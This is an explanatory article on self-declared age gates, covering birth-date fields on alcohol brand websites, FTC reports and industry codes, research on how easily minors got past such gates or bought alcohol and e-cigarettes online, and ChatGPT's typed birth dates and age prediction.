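# Self-entered birth dates as age checks, from alcohol websites to AI assistants

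## What is a self-declared age gate?

An age gate is a screen or rule that admits or refuses people according to their age. The gate is self-declared when the operator accepts a person's stated age or birth date without outside evidence. This practice is called self-declaration, or self-attestation in some research. Alcohol companies have used such gates on their websites for more than two decades, and makers of AI assistants now collect birth dates in much the same way.

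The *Crafting A Legacy* page on the website of The Glendronach, a Scotch whisky, shows visitors the words "Please verify your age" and a field for a birth date. People who open an account with ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant, also give a date of birth, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. In both cases, nobody checks the date against a document when it is entered.

The whisky site is advertising, and a visitor who enters too recent a year normally can't get in. A new ChatGPT user who gives an age under 18 still gets an account, but OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the account automatically comes with safeguards that reduce exposure to sensitive content. The gate there restricts only certain features.

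### From typed date to decision

The software behind the birth-date field uses the typed date and today's date to calculate the user's age in completed years, then compares that age with a threshold. On 5 December 2026, a gate set at 21 admits anyone who types 5 December 2005 or earlier, and a gate set at 18 admits anyone who types 5 December 2008 or earlier. The arithmetic is reliable, so errors come from the date the user enters.

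The law usually sets the age threshold. A minor here means anyone below that threshold, which is 21 for alcohol in the United States and usually 18 for alcohol elsewhere and for adult features of AI products. Because the legal drinking age varies by country, some brands also need to know the visitor's country. Tamnavulin's *Our whisky* page has fields for both location and date of birth. Speyburn, another whisky brand, leaves visitors to work out the legal age themselves and click "I am of legal drinking age in my location", without entering a date.

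Alcohol companies have mostly asked website visitors for a birth date rather than a click. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered 14 large alcohol suppliers to describe their online marketing. Its report, *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2014), covers the 461 brand websites that those suppliers ran in 2011. Most required a birth date, while about 13 percent had only a box to tick. E-cigarette sites more often ask for a click. In *Measuring the Prevalence and Variety of Online Age Gates*, Dhesi and Apthorpe (2025) captured the first screens of 243 e-cigarette sites and found age gates on 103, of which 100 relied on self-declaration. Of those 100, 81 required a click on a button that named the age, 10 had date fields, 7 required a click to confirm "legal age" without giving a number, and 2 displayed an age limit but required no action.

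After the comparison, the software may store the result. The suppliers told the FTC that they placed a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser, once somebody had passed. It lasted a few hours on some sites and much longer on others. Aberlour's *Our Whisky* page offers the same thing as a "Remember me" box, with a warning not to tick it on a computer that people under the legal drinking age can use. The cookie applies to anyone who uses that browser, so a teenager who opens the family laptop after a parent has passed the gate may never see it.

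A site can also store refusals, so that a visitor who has just entered 2012 as their birth year cannot press the back button and enter 1992. Otherwise, the visitor can try again with an earlier date.

### Evidence, evaluation, claim, decision

People use the phrase "age check" for both a date field on a whisky brand's website and a passport scan, which makes it hard to say what either achieves. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026), a review of 85 publications on age checks and children, divides every check into four parts: the evidence a person supplies or a system observes, the component that evaluates it, the resulting claim about age, and the decision somebody makes based on that claim. Researchers described all four parts for only 159 of the 251 checks in the review, and most often left out the decision.

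The division becomes useful at the third step. Suppose a service has marked two users "over 18". One uploaded a passport, and a verification company established that it was genuine, current and hers. The other typed 1 January 1990 as a birth date. The service may hold the same claim about both, and a later reader can't tell from the words "over 18" which user had a passport. Ma and colleagues note that provenance, the record of where a claim came from, tends to disappear once the claim exists. The service then bases its decision only on the claim, even though the claim's strength depends almost entirely on the evidence.

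The same four parts describe checks that otherwise have little in common:

| Check | Evidence | Evaluation | Claim | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisky brand's website, US visitor | Typed birth date | Date arithmetic | 21 or over | Show or withhold the site |
| Passport check | Passport, and a match with its holder | Test of the document, then date arithmetic | 18 or over | Open or refuse the service |
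| ChatGPT sign-up | Typed birth date | Date arithmetic | Under 18, or 18 and over | Teen or adult version |
| ChatGPT age prediction | Topics, hours of use, age of the account | Prediction software | Probably under 18, or not | Teen or adult version |

### The vocabulary of stronger checks

Age assurance means any way of establishing a user's age or age group, from a typed date to a passport scan. Age verification is the kind that uses authoritative evidence, such as an identity document or a bank or government record. The international standard, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), defines age verification as "calculating the difference between a verified year or date of birth" and a later date. The whisky gate does the same calculation with an unverified date. For a date to count as verified, ISO requires that the document be genuine, belong to the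 person who presents it, and be neither expired nor revoked.

Age estimation software estimates a person's age from physical features, usually in a selfie. Because the estimates are inexact, an operator may set a buffer age above the legal one and require further proof from anyone who appears younger than the buffer age. For example, a service restricted to people aged 18 and over could require a document from everyone whose estimated age is below 25. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, calls this a "challenge age approach".

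Age inference means guessing a user's age from behaviour or account data that the service already holds. OpenAI calls its version age prediction. ChatGPT's system uses signals such as the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use the product and how long the account has existed, and its result can override the birth date the user typed. If it places someone aged 18 or over in the teen version, they can prove their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. One account can go through self-declaration, inference, estimation and verification in turn.

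Any of these checks can make two kinds of error. In a false pass, the check treats a minor as an adult, and in a false block, it treats an adult as a minor. These terms are clearer than "false positive", which can mean either error depending on whether the tester counts "adult" or "minor" as the positive result.

Two further terms describe how an age claim reaches a service. An age signal is an age bracket that a phone, operating system or app store passes to an app. An age credential is a digital proof, issued once, that its holder is over a given age. In ISO's example, a smartphone wallet computes a cryptographic proof of "over 18" and sends only that to the service. In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish how age is established from how the result reaches a service, whether online, through the device or through a credential.

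Separating an age signal's route from the evidence behind it matters especially for typed dates, because the same route can carry weak or strong evidence. Ma and colleagues note that this evidence can be a self-report, a payment check or a facial check. A birth date that a child typed while setting up a phone can therefore reach an app as an age bracket from the operating system. The interfaces app developers use report the source of the bracket, but the Texas and California statutes on such signals do not require this.

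Outside technical standards, few people keep to these distinctions. Ma and colleagues found "age verification" in 63 of their 85 publications, for everything from document checks to self-reports. The FTC's *COPPA* policy statement of February 2026 uses the phrase for verification, estimation and inference together. The Glendronach uses the term most loosely, asking visitors to "Please verify your age" when nobody checks the date they enter. British law is stricter. Section 230 of the Online Safety Act 2023 excludes self-declaration "without more" from both "age verification" and "age estimation".

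### Where alcohol gates stand

An alcohol company's own website exists to advertise, so a minor who gets through is exposed to marketing, and the company controls both the age gate and the content behind it. The FTC weighed that harm against adults' interest in seeing advertisements without giving up personal information. It declined to recommend asking ordinary viewers for more than a country and a date of birth, but it wanted every site to ask for that date instead of using a tick-box. For people who register for a brand's mailing list, it considered a check against an outside database good practice, and two of the 14 suppliers already ran one before sending any marketing.

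A brand's page on a social platform has no date field of its own. Facebook instead limited alcohol brand pages to US users who had registered as 21 or over. It relied on a date that the user had typed, perhaps years earlier, to open an account on a service with a minimum age of 13. The FTC noted that millions of children had misstated their age to do so. The false age rises with the real one, so a child who claimed to be 13 at the age of 10 becomes 21 in Facebook's records at 18. Other platforms left more to the brand. YouTube offered alcohol companies a date field or a limit to registered adults, but two of the suppliers used only a notice that anyone watching the video represented themselves as old enough to drink.

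Shops that sell and deliver alcohol have a legal duty to sell only to people of legal age, which all 50 US states require. For online sales, the FTC recommended an age check by an outside company. Delivery also allows a second check when the courier hands over the alcohol. Ma and colleagues cite a study in Estonia whose researchers placed test orders with online alcohol sellers. Buyers ticked a box to say they were old enough when they entered the store, and couriers were supposed to check their identification at the door. The tick box relied on the buyer's word, while the courier could compare a document with the buyer's face. We can therefore learn little about shops from studies of date fields on brand websites, and good checks by couriers are not evidence that date fields work.

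### Three jobs

An age gate is meant to keep minors out. A self-declared gate can turn away only those who answer truthfully or give up when they see the question. Its failures are false passes, meaning minors who get through, and researchers have tried to count these on alcohol sites.

Visitors can also learn from a gate that an age rule exists. Every visitor to Aberlour's page sees "You have to be over 21 to enter this site", including the 16-year-old who then types a false date. On the site of InchDairnie, a Scottish distillery, anyone who answers "no" to the age question gets an apology and a reminder that only people old enough to drink may enter. Measuring this effect would require finding out whether visitors learned of the rule and whether it changed what they did, which a count of false passes would not show.

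An age gate's least visible job is to establish what the operator can be said to know about a user's age. The clearest example is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 US law that requires operators to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. For a site aimed at a general audience, this duty arises only when the operator has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is a child. According to FTC staff guidance, such an operator need not investigate its visitors' ages, but it gains that knowledge if, for example, a worried parent writes in about their child. A typed birth date can also provide it, so an operator that asks for ages may be liable if it neither screens out children under 13 nor gets their parents' consent.

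These jobs can conflict. Visitors are most likely to answer honestly when they cannot tell which answer will let them in, so FTC staff recommend a neutral question. Under their guidance, visitors should be able to enter any month and year, and the menu should not be limited to birth years that make everyone 13 or older. The page should not announce that younger children cannot take part, because that encourages them to lie. Staff also recommend a cookie to stop a child from going back and entering a different age. Aberlour's notice shows the limit above the date field, which publicises the rule well but makes the notice a poor way to collect true birth dates. The FTC guidance does not govern Aberlour, because COPPA's age limit is 13 and a whisky site's is the drinking age, but the problem is the same. A gate should therefore be judged separately on each job.

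A stronger age check can also change an operator's legal duties. The FTC noted in its 2026 policy statement that if a general-audience operator's check identifies a user as 11, the operator has actual knowledge that the user is a child. To avoid discouraging better checks, the agency promised not to act against operators that collect personal information solely to determine age without first getting a parent's consent, provided they delete it promptly and meet several other conditions. An operator that relies on typed birth dates takes on COPPA's duties only for children who answer truthfully and those it learns about in some other way.

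## How well did birth-date gates keep minors off alcohol brand websites?

American alcohol companies put age gates on their websites under voluntary codes written by three trade associations, the Beer Institute, the Wine Institute and the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS). The FTC monitors compliance with the codes. It has preferred this arrangement to regulation, partly because the First Amendment protects advertising and limits what the government could order. Adam Barry, a health researcher at Texas A&M who tested the gates in 2020, told the university that no US legislation specified how an age check on an alcohol site should work.

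### From a reminder to a birth date

When FTC staff examined alcohol websites in 1997, it was unclear whether the industry codes covered the internet. The Beer Institute and DISCUS responded by extending their codes to websites and requiring members to post a reminder about the legal purchase age. Both associations also offered members' web addresses to makers of parental-control software so that filters could block the sites. The Wine Institute's code still had no rule on online advertising.

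Gates that required a typed birth date came later and spread quickly. The FTC counted age gates for its 1999 report, for *Alcohol Marketing and Advertising* (2003), and for its 2008 and 2014 reports.

| Report | Websites covered | How they handled age |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1999 | 30, reviewed by FTC staff | 24 posted a reminder; 5 asked for an age and refused visitors under 21 |
| FTC, 2003 | More than 80, run by 9 companies | All beer sites and most wine sites admitted only visitors who stated an age over 21; most spirits sites had a box to click |
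| FTC, 2008 | 223, run by 12 companies | 197 asked for a birth date; 10 had a box to tick; 16 had no check |
| FTC, 2014 | 461, run by 14 companies | Most asked for a birth date; about 13 percent had a box to tick |

In 1999 the FTC treated any age gate as a "best practice" that other companies should copy. One company told the agency that its site had refused nearly 10,000 visitors who entered an age under 21, a figure that means little without the total number of visitors. Another planned to ask for an age at several places on its site and shut out anyone whose answers differed. The FTC warned that there were "no foolproof measures" for keeping minors off a website, so it also wanted companies to remove content that would attract them.

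The 2003 report has the first figures on how birth-date fields affect a site's traffic. At three companies, between 30 and 70 percent of visitors left without entering a date. The FTC could not tell whether they were under 21, disliked the inconvenience or worried about their privacy.

The FTC also gave reasons for accepting a typed date, and it has largely kept to them since. It argued that people have to seek out a vodka brand's website, whereas television commercials reach whoever is watching. The agency conceded that some visitors would type a false date, but the alternative was to collect enough personal information from every visitor to verify their age. It concluded that a typed date "may be sufficient" if a site's content was unlikely to appeal to minors. It said companies should consider checking visitors' details against government records if their sites appealed strongly to minors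 or took orders for alcohol.

By 2008 most sites had a birth-date field, and the FTC asked companies to use neutral questions and tracking tools that blocked second attempts. It also cited a stronger check on Bud.TV, an online entertainment channel that Anheuser-Busch, the brewer of Budweiser, had opened in February 2007 with a system that verified visitors' ages. The FTC recommended that companies consider similar verification wherever they could not avoid content that appealed to minors.

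Some critics wanted outside age verification before anyone could view an alcohol site or brand page. In its 2014 report, the FTC rejected this on privacy grounds and settled on a typed birth date for every site.

The FTC gave no separate reason at that point for preferring a birth date to a tick-box, and it had no data on how many people under 21 passed either kind of gate. But its 2008 advice to ask neutral questions suggests a reason, since a box labelled "I am 21 or older" shows visitors which answer will let them in.

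Few companies had acted on the advice about second attempts. According to the FTC, four of the 14 companies, with 85 brands between them, stored a blocking cookie in the browser of anyone who had twice entered an age under 21.

### What the codes ask for now

DISCUS last updated its spirits code, the *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing* (2025), in July 2025. Under the code, suppliers "should" use an age check with month, day and year on the websites they control. The method may vary with the technology, and DISCUS's examples include a page at the entrance, a check by email or instant message, and a database of registered users of legal age. Suppliers' sites should also remind visitors of the legal purchase age, as in the 1990s.

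DISCUS calls this "age affirmation". The website clause contains nothing about outside evidence or what should happen when a refused visitor tries again. The clause in DISCUS's *Code of Responsible Practices* (2023) was nearly identical but covered only sites controlled by DISCUS members.

The beer industry had a similar rule when the FTC last described it. Under the digital guidelines that the Beer Institute added to its code in 2011, brewers could have a "dialogue" with people online only after confirming that they were of legal drinking age, either by asking for a birth date or by limiting the site to registered users of that age.

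Enforcement depends on complaints. Complaints to DISCUS go to a review board of at least five of the association's directors or people they designate. If the board finds a violation, it urges the advertiser to change or withdraw the material and publishes its decision. A company that fixes the problem within three business days of an informal complaint avoids the full procedure and stays anonymous.

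The FTC counted 20 complaints to the DISCUS board between 2009 and 2012. The board upheld three of the eight against DISCUS members, and all three companies complied. It upheld ten of the 12 against non-members. Over the same years, the Beer Institute's board received one complaint and the Wine Institute received none. These low totals are poor evidence that the gates work, because they cover every kind of alcohol advertising and a parent who sees a child retype a birth year is unlikely to know that such a board exists.

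### Changing the year

Researchers outside the industry have tested the gates directly. Radoš Krnel, Levičnik and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed this work in *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*. They searched three databases in May and June 2021, searched other sources by hand, and selected 14 studies from an initial 4,690 records. Eleven examined age gates on brand websites, social platforms or both.

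Early studies of websites mostly showed that age gates existed. Gordon (2011) looked for the websites of 40 leading alcohol brands in the United Kingdom, where the legal age to buy alcohol is 18. He found sites for 27 of the brands, and every site had some form of age message or control.

Jones and colleagues (2014) tried to enter alcohol brand websites in Australia, where the legal drinking age is 18. Only half of the websites asked for a date of birth, and none prevented a refused visitor from trying again. They also found a brand website that admitted visitors whatever date they entered.

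The same team tested commercial internet filters sold in Australia, which parents install to block unsuitable sites. Even the most effective filter let through a third of the alcohol sites. The American codes of the late 1990s had relied on such filters as a second safeguard.

The most detailed test of American sites is a 2020 study by Barry and colleagues. They examined the 23 websites they found for the 25 alcohol brands most popular with American adolescents, a better choice for this purpose than the best-selling brands overall. All 23 had an age gate. Twenty-one asked for a date of birth, and two had a yes/no box. When the researchers first entered a birth date that made them younger than 21, every site refused them, and they then tried again.

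Five of the 23 sites (22 percent) blocked further attempts. According to Radoš Krnel and colleagues, 56 percent still granted entry when a date of 21 or over followed the under-age ones. Their wording doesn't make clear whether that is 56 percent of the other 18 sites, which would be ten, or of all 23, which would be 13. Texas A&M described the result more strongly, reporting that visitors could get into the "vast majority" of the sites by entering dates until one worked. On any reading, a teenager who first entered a real birth date could often get in by entering a false one. Barry concluded that "someone with limited math abilities" could overcome the gates.

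The industry followed the FTC's advice only in part. In 2008 the agency had asked companies to block second attempts at entering a birth date. The four companies that did so in 2011 accounted for 85 brands, while the 14 companies in the FTC's study ran 461 brand websites. Nine years later, Barry and colleagues found a block on about one site in five. Comparing brands with websites is rough, but it gives no sign of progress. Date fields, which the FTC had requested just as clearly, had meanwhile become almost universal on the sites that American adolescents were most likely to look for.

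### Invented teenagers on social platforms

Social platforms can hide a brand's page from anyone whose registered age is too low. To test this, researchers created accounts for fictitious teenagers, gave them an age below the legal limit for alcohol, and then tried to view, follow and comment on the pages of alcohol brands. Radoš Krnel and colleagues tabulate the results, of which these are the main ones:

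| Year and country | Platform | What the under-age profiles could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, United States | Facebook | Open 6 of 12 brand pages |
| 2011, United Kingdom | Facebook | Open no official brand page |
| 2014, United Kingdom (first study) | Facebook | Open none of 5 brand pages |
| 2014, United Kingdom (first study) | YouTube | Open and subscribe to all 5 brand channels |
| 2014, United Kingdom (second study) | Facebook, Twitter | Open no brand's page at first, but pass Twitter's gate by trying again |
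| 2014, United States | YouTube | Subscribe to all 16 brand channels, and view about two-thirds |
| 2015, United States | Instagram, Twitter | See and comment on all brands' posts, but not follow brands on Twitter |
| 2021, Australia | Facebook, Instagram | Open 5 percent of brand accounts on Facebook and 28 percent on Instagram |

YouTube and Instagram come out badly. In the American study of 2015, Barry and colleagues set up ten profiles, some under 21 and some over. On Instagram, the under-age profiles received exactly the same alcohol marketing as the adults. (Radoš Krnel and colleagues attribute this result at one point to Barry's website study of 2020, but their table has it in the right place.)

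On Twitter, one British team in 2014 found no age restriction on the brand accounts it examined, while another found a gate that refused its fictitious 15-year-old. The results may differ because of what each team tried to do, since the American study of 2015 found that Twitter's gate stopped under-age profiles from following a brand but let anyone read the brand's posts.

Facebook did much better, at least in Britain, where it kept the under-age profile away from official alcohol pages in all three tests. In one of them, Winpenny and colleagues also gave their profile interests such as drinking, pubs and beer, and still saw no advertisements from the official pages. Radoš Krnel and colleagues write that age gates were mostly successful in only one study, but their own table shows better results for Facebook than that. Their broader judgement that the gates were "largely ineffective" fits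 the brand websites, YouTube and Instagram better than Facebook.

Facebook's success was limited because brands had to switch on the age restriction, and many did not. Kauppila and colleagues (2019) found that only 63 percent of Finnish and 62 percent of Swedish alcohol brands with a Facebook account had done so. On Instagram the share was 13 percent in Finland and zero in Sweden. In Australia, the industry's own advertising scheme requires companies to use age restrictions on their accounts, but Pierce and colleagues (2021) found that more than a quarter of the Instagram accounts they studied were open to users under 18.

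The restriction also covered only official pages, and most alcohol content on Facebook came from elsewhere. Of 8,476 alcohol-related items that one British team found there in 2011, it could clearly identify 40 as official. Winpenny's under-age profile could not open the official pages of the five brands, but it reached more than 70 percent of the unofficial pages about drinks brands, 96 percent of the applications, and every group and event. A 15-year-old could therefore see a beer brand's logo, jokes and party photographs without getting past the gate.

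The website and platform tests differed in design. Barry's website testers got in by entering a false birth date, whereas the fictitious teenagers on the platforms had accounts registered with ages below the legal limit. When Facebook shut out a profile registered as 14, it therefore acted correctly on the stated age, but the test didn't measure whether it would have stopped a real 14-year-old who had registered as 21. YouTube's and Instagram's failures are worse because they let in users who had stated that they were too young.

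Radoš Krnel and colleagues note that nearly every platform in the studies has since changed its sign-up process, advertising rules and age checks several times, so all these findings describe how the platforms behaved between roughly 2009 and 2021.

### How many minors got in?

In all of these tests, researchers typed the dates and ran the accounts, so the results show how easily somebody could get past a gate, but not how many people under the legal age tried, how many succeeded, or whether those who did went on to drink more. The FTC acknowledged in 2014 that it knew of no data on how many teenagers lied about their age to enter an alcohol site. As many as half of teenagers had admitted in surveys to lying about their age online, but those surveys covered websites and services in general.

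Companies have better data, and a little of it is public. One told the FTC that the gate at a popular brand website turned away about 38 percent of visitors. Another reported that 33 percent of visitors to a mobile page did not get past the gate. The FTC reasonably took these figures as a sign that gates can deter access. But some of those visitors were surely adults who did not want to give a birth date, and some may have come back a minute later with a different year, so the figures don't show how many minors the gates kept out.

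One set of numbers in the 2014 report comes closer to a count of false passes. Three suppliers checked people against an outside database, two for registered customers and one before selling wine online, and one of the three reported its results. The database service confirmed that 83 percent of the people it checked were of legal age and found that 3 percent were under 21. It could not verify the other 14 percent, for reasons such as an initial in place of a first name, a surname in the wrong box or an incomplete street address.

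Taken at face value, these results mean that a small minority of the people who presented themselves as adults were confirmed to be under 21, and that at most 17 percent could have been, if every unverified person was a minor. Neither figure applies to a brand's ordinary visitors, because the people in this sample had chosen to give a name and address, which a teenager who only wants to look around has no reason to do. A teenager who did register could also have entered a parent's details and been counted as a confirmed adult.

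The evidence linking the gates to drinking is weaker still. Radoš Krnel and colleagues cite longitudinal studies in which young people who saw more alcohol marketing were more likely to start drinking and to drink in harmful ways. But those studies cover all kinds of alcohol marketing, and none of the gate tests followed young people over time.

Brand websites may also account for only a small part of the alcohol marketing that minors see online. In a survey of 9,380 pupils aged 10 to 18 in four European countries, which the review also cites, more than 65 percent recalled alcohol advertisements on web pages and more than 33 percent had received promotional emails that mentioned alcohol brands. Much of that advertising may have reached them through sites without age gates. Better gates on brand websites would not reduce that exposure.

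### The industry's reply

Alcohol companies can answer that they place nearly all their advertising in front of adult audiences, and the FTC's data support them. In the first half of 2011, the industry's standard required that adults aged 21 or over make up at least 70 percent of each advertisement's audience. Across television, radio, print and ungated websites, 93.1 percent of placements met the standard, and these accounted for 97.3 percent of impressions (one impression is one person seeing one advertisement once). Online, 99.5 percent of placements met it. The industry has since raised the minimum to 71.6 percent and then to 73.8 percent, the figure in the current DISCUS code. DISCUS describes its code as having "more rigorous standards than the government could require" under the First Amendment.

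The figures are accurate, but they don't measure how much alcohol advertising reached people under 21. The industry's standard requires that people aged 21 or over make up a set share of the audience, roughly their share of the US population, so a programme that the whole country watched would pass. Even with near-perfect compliance, 14.6 percent of the combined audience in early 2011 was under 21. The 14 companies' advertisements in those media produced 70.8 billion impressions in six months, so about ten billion of them reached people too young to buy the product.

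The placement figures leave out gated sites. On brand websites and social pages, the industry aimed for an entirely adult audience and relied on visitors to state their ages. The FTC estimated that alcohol marketing on gated media might have produced as many as 50 billion impressions in the same six months, compared with 11.5 billion on the ungated websites that the placement standard covered. It advised caution with the larger figure because some companies had incomplete records and a few could supply only worldwide totals. Even if the true figure was half as large, most of the industry's online marketing was behind gates that relied on self-declared ages, and the 99.5 percent compliance rate did not cover it.

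The industry has a better argument in the FTC's 2003 reasoning that a typed date is enough where the content has little appeal for minors. At that time, FTC staff found most brand sites mild, full of recipes, brand history and branded golf shirts. Later studies reached different conclusions about whether companies kept to content of this kind. Gordon judged that some British brand websites borrowed from youth culture in ways that could appeal to people under 18. Noel and Babor (2017) checked 50 Facebook advertisements from alcohol brands that sponsored the 2015 Super Bowl against the guidelines of the International Alliance for Responsible Drinking, a body funded by large producers. They found that 82 percent broke at least one guideline, though many breaches concerned claims about success or health rather than age. Kauppila and colleagues, by contrast, found breaches of the industry's codes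 in only seven of 1,204 posts by Finnish and Swedish brands.

Barry told Texas A&M that the companies' requests for a birth date felt more like concern about liability than about the welfare of users. His tests can't establish a motive, but they show that four-fifths of the sites most relevant to American teenagers lacked an inexpensive block on second attempts that some competitors had been using since at least 2011.

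## Did age checks work better when alcohol was sold online?

Unlike a brand website, an online shop can check a customer's age a second time, at the door. *Internet Alcohol Sales to Minors* (Williams and Ribisl, 2012) was the first peer-reviewed test of both checks. Rebecca Williams and Kurt Ribisl, public-health researchers at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), had already spent more than a decade studying how minors bought cigarettes online.

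### One hundred orders

In July 2011, eight buyers aged 18 to 20 tried to order alcohol from 100 popular websites that shipped to North Carolina, where the legal age is 21. They chose the cheapest product and paid with prepaid Visa cards. They could lie about their age by ticking a box or typing a false birth date, but had to show their own driving licence if anyone asked for identification. North Carolina licences for people under 21 are vertical, with a coloured border and the date the holder turns 21.

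Forty-five orders reached the buyers.

| Checkpoint | Orders that got this far | Stopped by an age check | Lost for other reasons | Orders that went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and payment | 100 | 12 | 16 | 72 |
| Delivery | 72 | 16 | 11 | 45 |

The 16 orders lost at the first stage were probably unrelated to age. Five failed because Visa declined the card, for instance, and vendors never filled four others. At the second stage, drivers returned 11 packages because nobody was home. Williams and Ribisl could not tell whether the drivers needed an age check, needed only a signature, or did not want to leave a parcel in that neighbourhood. An age check therefore definitely stopped 28 of the 100 orders.

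At the order stage, 41 vendors did not try to establish the buyer's age. Others asked buyers to tick a box, or stated that anyone who submitted an order certified their age by doing so. Thirty-nine asked for a birth date. The buyers entered a false one every time, and only three of those orders failed an age check. Williams and Ribisl suspected that these three vendors had compared the date with government records, since the false date would otherwise have passed. All five vendors that asked for a licence number or a copy of the licence refused the sale.

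Vendors whose age check could in principle have worked (a birth date, a licence or an outside verification service) delivered 13 of 41 orders, while the other vendors delivered 32 of 59. The date field can't explain much of that gap. Sellers careful enough to ask for a date may have been more likely to pay for an age check at delivery, though Williams and Ribisl did not test this.

Couriers had instructions to check age on 47 packages, counting 16 that they refused to hand over and whose labels the researchers therefore never saw. The drivers behaved as follows:

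| What the driver did with a package that required an age check | Packages |
|---|---|
| Checked and refused | 16 |
| Tried to check, then handed it over anyway | 14 |
| Handed it over without checking | 12 |
| Left it at the door | 5 |

Twelve of the 14 mishandled checks were on FedEx deliveries, and the other two were on UPS deliveries. Some drivers took the buyer's word. Others looked at the vertical licence without realising it meant the buyer was under 21. Four buyers collected the alcohol from a courier's depot after showing a licence that proved they were too young. One clerk pointed to the line showing that the buyer would turn 21 in 2014 and said "OK!"

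According to a press release from the UNC Center for Health Promotion and Disease Prevention, where Williams worked, drivers left 36 percent of these packages at the door. But the paper's figures show that drivers handed most of that 36 percent directly to the buyer, which is arguably worse because they could see the person.

The other 14 orders that arrived came in packages with no age-check label at all, so the driver had no particular reason to ask.

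A success rate of 45 percent is close to the rate in earlier studies of American shops where nobody enforced the law. Young-looking buyers in those shops got alcohol without identification in 45 to 50 percent of attempts. In Lithuanian shops in 2022, close to 45 percent of under-age test shoppers could buy alcohol, according to *A mystery-shopping study to test enforcement of minimum legal purchasing age*.

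Williams also tested eBay and reported the results in a 2013 letter to the journal *Addiction*. According to the UNC Center for Health Promotion and Disease Prevention, two eBay sellers sold alcohol to under-age buyers without checking their ages. For the wine deliveries, the seller had asked FedEx to verify the recipient's age, but FedEx did not. eBay sellers also sent alcohol through the US Postal Service, which federal law forbids, and one order arrived a second time for free. After ABC's *20/20* filmed a teenager buying alcohol on the site, eBay told its sellers of "collectible" alcohol to sell only empty bottles, but it did not change its rules for approved wine sellers. Two sellers are too few to estimate a rate, but the wine deliveries failed in the way the larger study had found most often, with the courier skipping an age check that the seller had paid for.

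### Home delivery in other countries

Lawmakers have mostly relied on age checks at delivery. *Online alcohol sales and home delivery* (Colbert, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the rules in 77 jurisdictions across six English-speaking countries and found that 72 allowed online sales with home delivery. Only seven, all American states, required sellers to verify age at purchase, and some of those limited the rule to wine. Seventy-one expected a check at delivery if the recipient might be under age, though in several places the duty was only implied.

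The gaps between these rules can leave a buyer with no check at all. New Zealand's official guidance treats two ticked boxes as a reasonable procedure, one on entering the site and one just before the sale, and does not mention a compulsory check at the door. The Australian states of South Australia, New South Wales and Tasmania let drivers leave alcohol unattended if the buyer had asked for this. At the time of the review, none of the three required a check at purchase, though New South Wales had passed a law requiring one for same-day orders from June 2022. Colbert, who had earlier examined Australian retailers' websites, told Medical Xpress (2020) that 69 percent advertised that they were willing to leave alcohol at an address without having verified the purchaser's age.

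Few researchers have placed test orders. Colbert and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2020 and found three such studies, two Dutch and one American, which was evidently Williams and Ribisl's. Retailers' compliance with the age limit ranged from zero to 46 percent. Surveys also suggest that checks are often skipped. In an Australian survey, 36 percent of customers under 25 said nobody had checked their identification when they bought alcohol through a delivery service, as did 58 percent in a New Zealand survey. The legal age is 18 in both countries, so most of these customers were probably adults, and the surveys don't show how often minors manage to buy alcohol.

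Delivery apps add another party. In Britain, Deliveroo takes the order, a licensed shop makes the sale, and a rider delivers the alcohol. Deliveroo's terms require riders to verify age, but the shop remains legally responsible under the Licensing Act 2003, as Sharpe, Bhuptani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Availability of Alcohol on an Online Third-Party Delivery Platform Across London Boroughs*. They counted 1,049 separate outlets selling alcohol through Deliveroo in London in the summer of 2023. Of the 20 alcohol-only outlets with the widest reach, 17 gave the address of a self-storage unit.

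Sharpe and colleagues cite a 2021 test by Serve Legal, which sends out young test customers. Its shoppers, all under 25, ordered age-restricted products through delivery platforms, and riders asked 45 percent of them for proof of age, compared with 78 percent for in-person purchases. This is probably the fairest available comparison of age checks at the doorstep and the shop counter, although it covers all age-restricted goods and doesn't measure sales to minors.

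There is little evidence on rapid delivery. *Online on-demand delivery services of food and alcohol* (Duthie, Pocock and colleagues, 2023) found 40 studies of services that deliver within two hours, of which only six dealt exclusively with alcohol and one used mystery shoppers. In April 2020, when many places were loosening delivery rules because of the pandemic, California's alcohol regulator reported after an enforcement exercise that minors were "routinely able" to buy alcohol from restaurants that delivered. Colorado's Liquor Enforcement Division tracks how well carriers perform. Stephen Gould, who runs a Colorado distillery, wrote in 2023 that its records showed a very high rate of legal deliveries for UPS and a very low one for FedEx, but he gave no figures. The charity Alcohol Change UK has recommended that police and trading standards officers in England and Wales routinely send buyers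 under 18 to test online sellers, according to ISSUP's *Online sales and deliveries of alcohol*.

### Cigarettes and e-cigarettes

The UNC team published its first large test of online cigarette sales in 2003, when no federal rules governed such sales. Teenagers managed to buy cigarettes about 92 percent of the time, Williams told UNC Lineberger, the university's cancer centre. Thousands of vendors operated across state lines, and one that lost a lawsuit could reopen at a new web address, so Williams and Ribisl proposed that governments stop payment processors and parcel carriers from serving the vendors. Federal measures in 2005 and 2009 did this for cigarettes.

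E-cigarettes initially fell outside those measures. North Carolina had its own law, which required online sellers to have an outside service check each buyer's age against public records. The team asked teenagers aged 14 to 17 to order from 98 e-cigarette sites, and the teenagers received 76.5 percent of their orders. Eighteen attempts failed for reasons unrelated to age checks, such as a broken website. Age checks stopped five of the other 80, so the teenagers succeeded in 93.7 percent of those attempts. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Few online e-cigarette vendors block sales to minors, study finds* (2015) reports that 35 percent of vendors asked for a birth date, which they could have compared with public records, but most did not. Five vendors claimed that the courier would verify age, but none of those couriers did. Drivers left 95 percent of the delivered orders at the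 door, according to Healio (2015), a medical news service.

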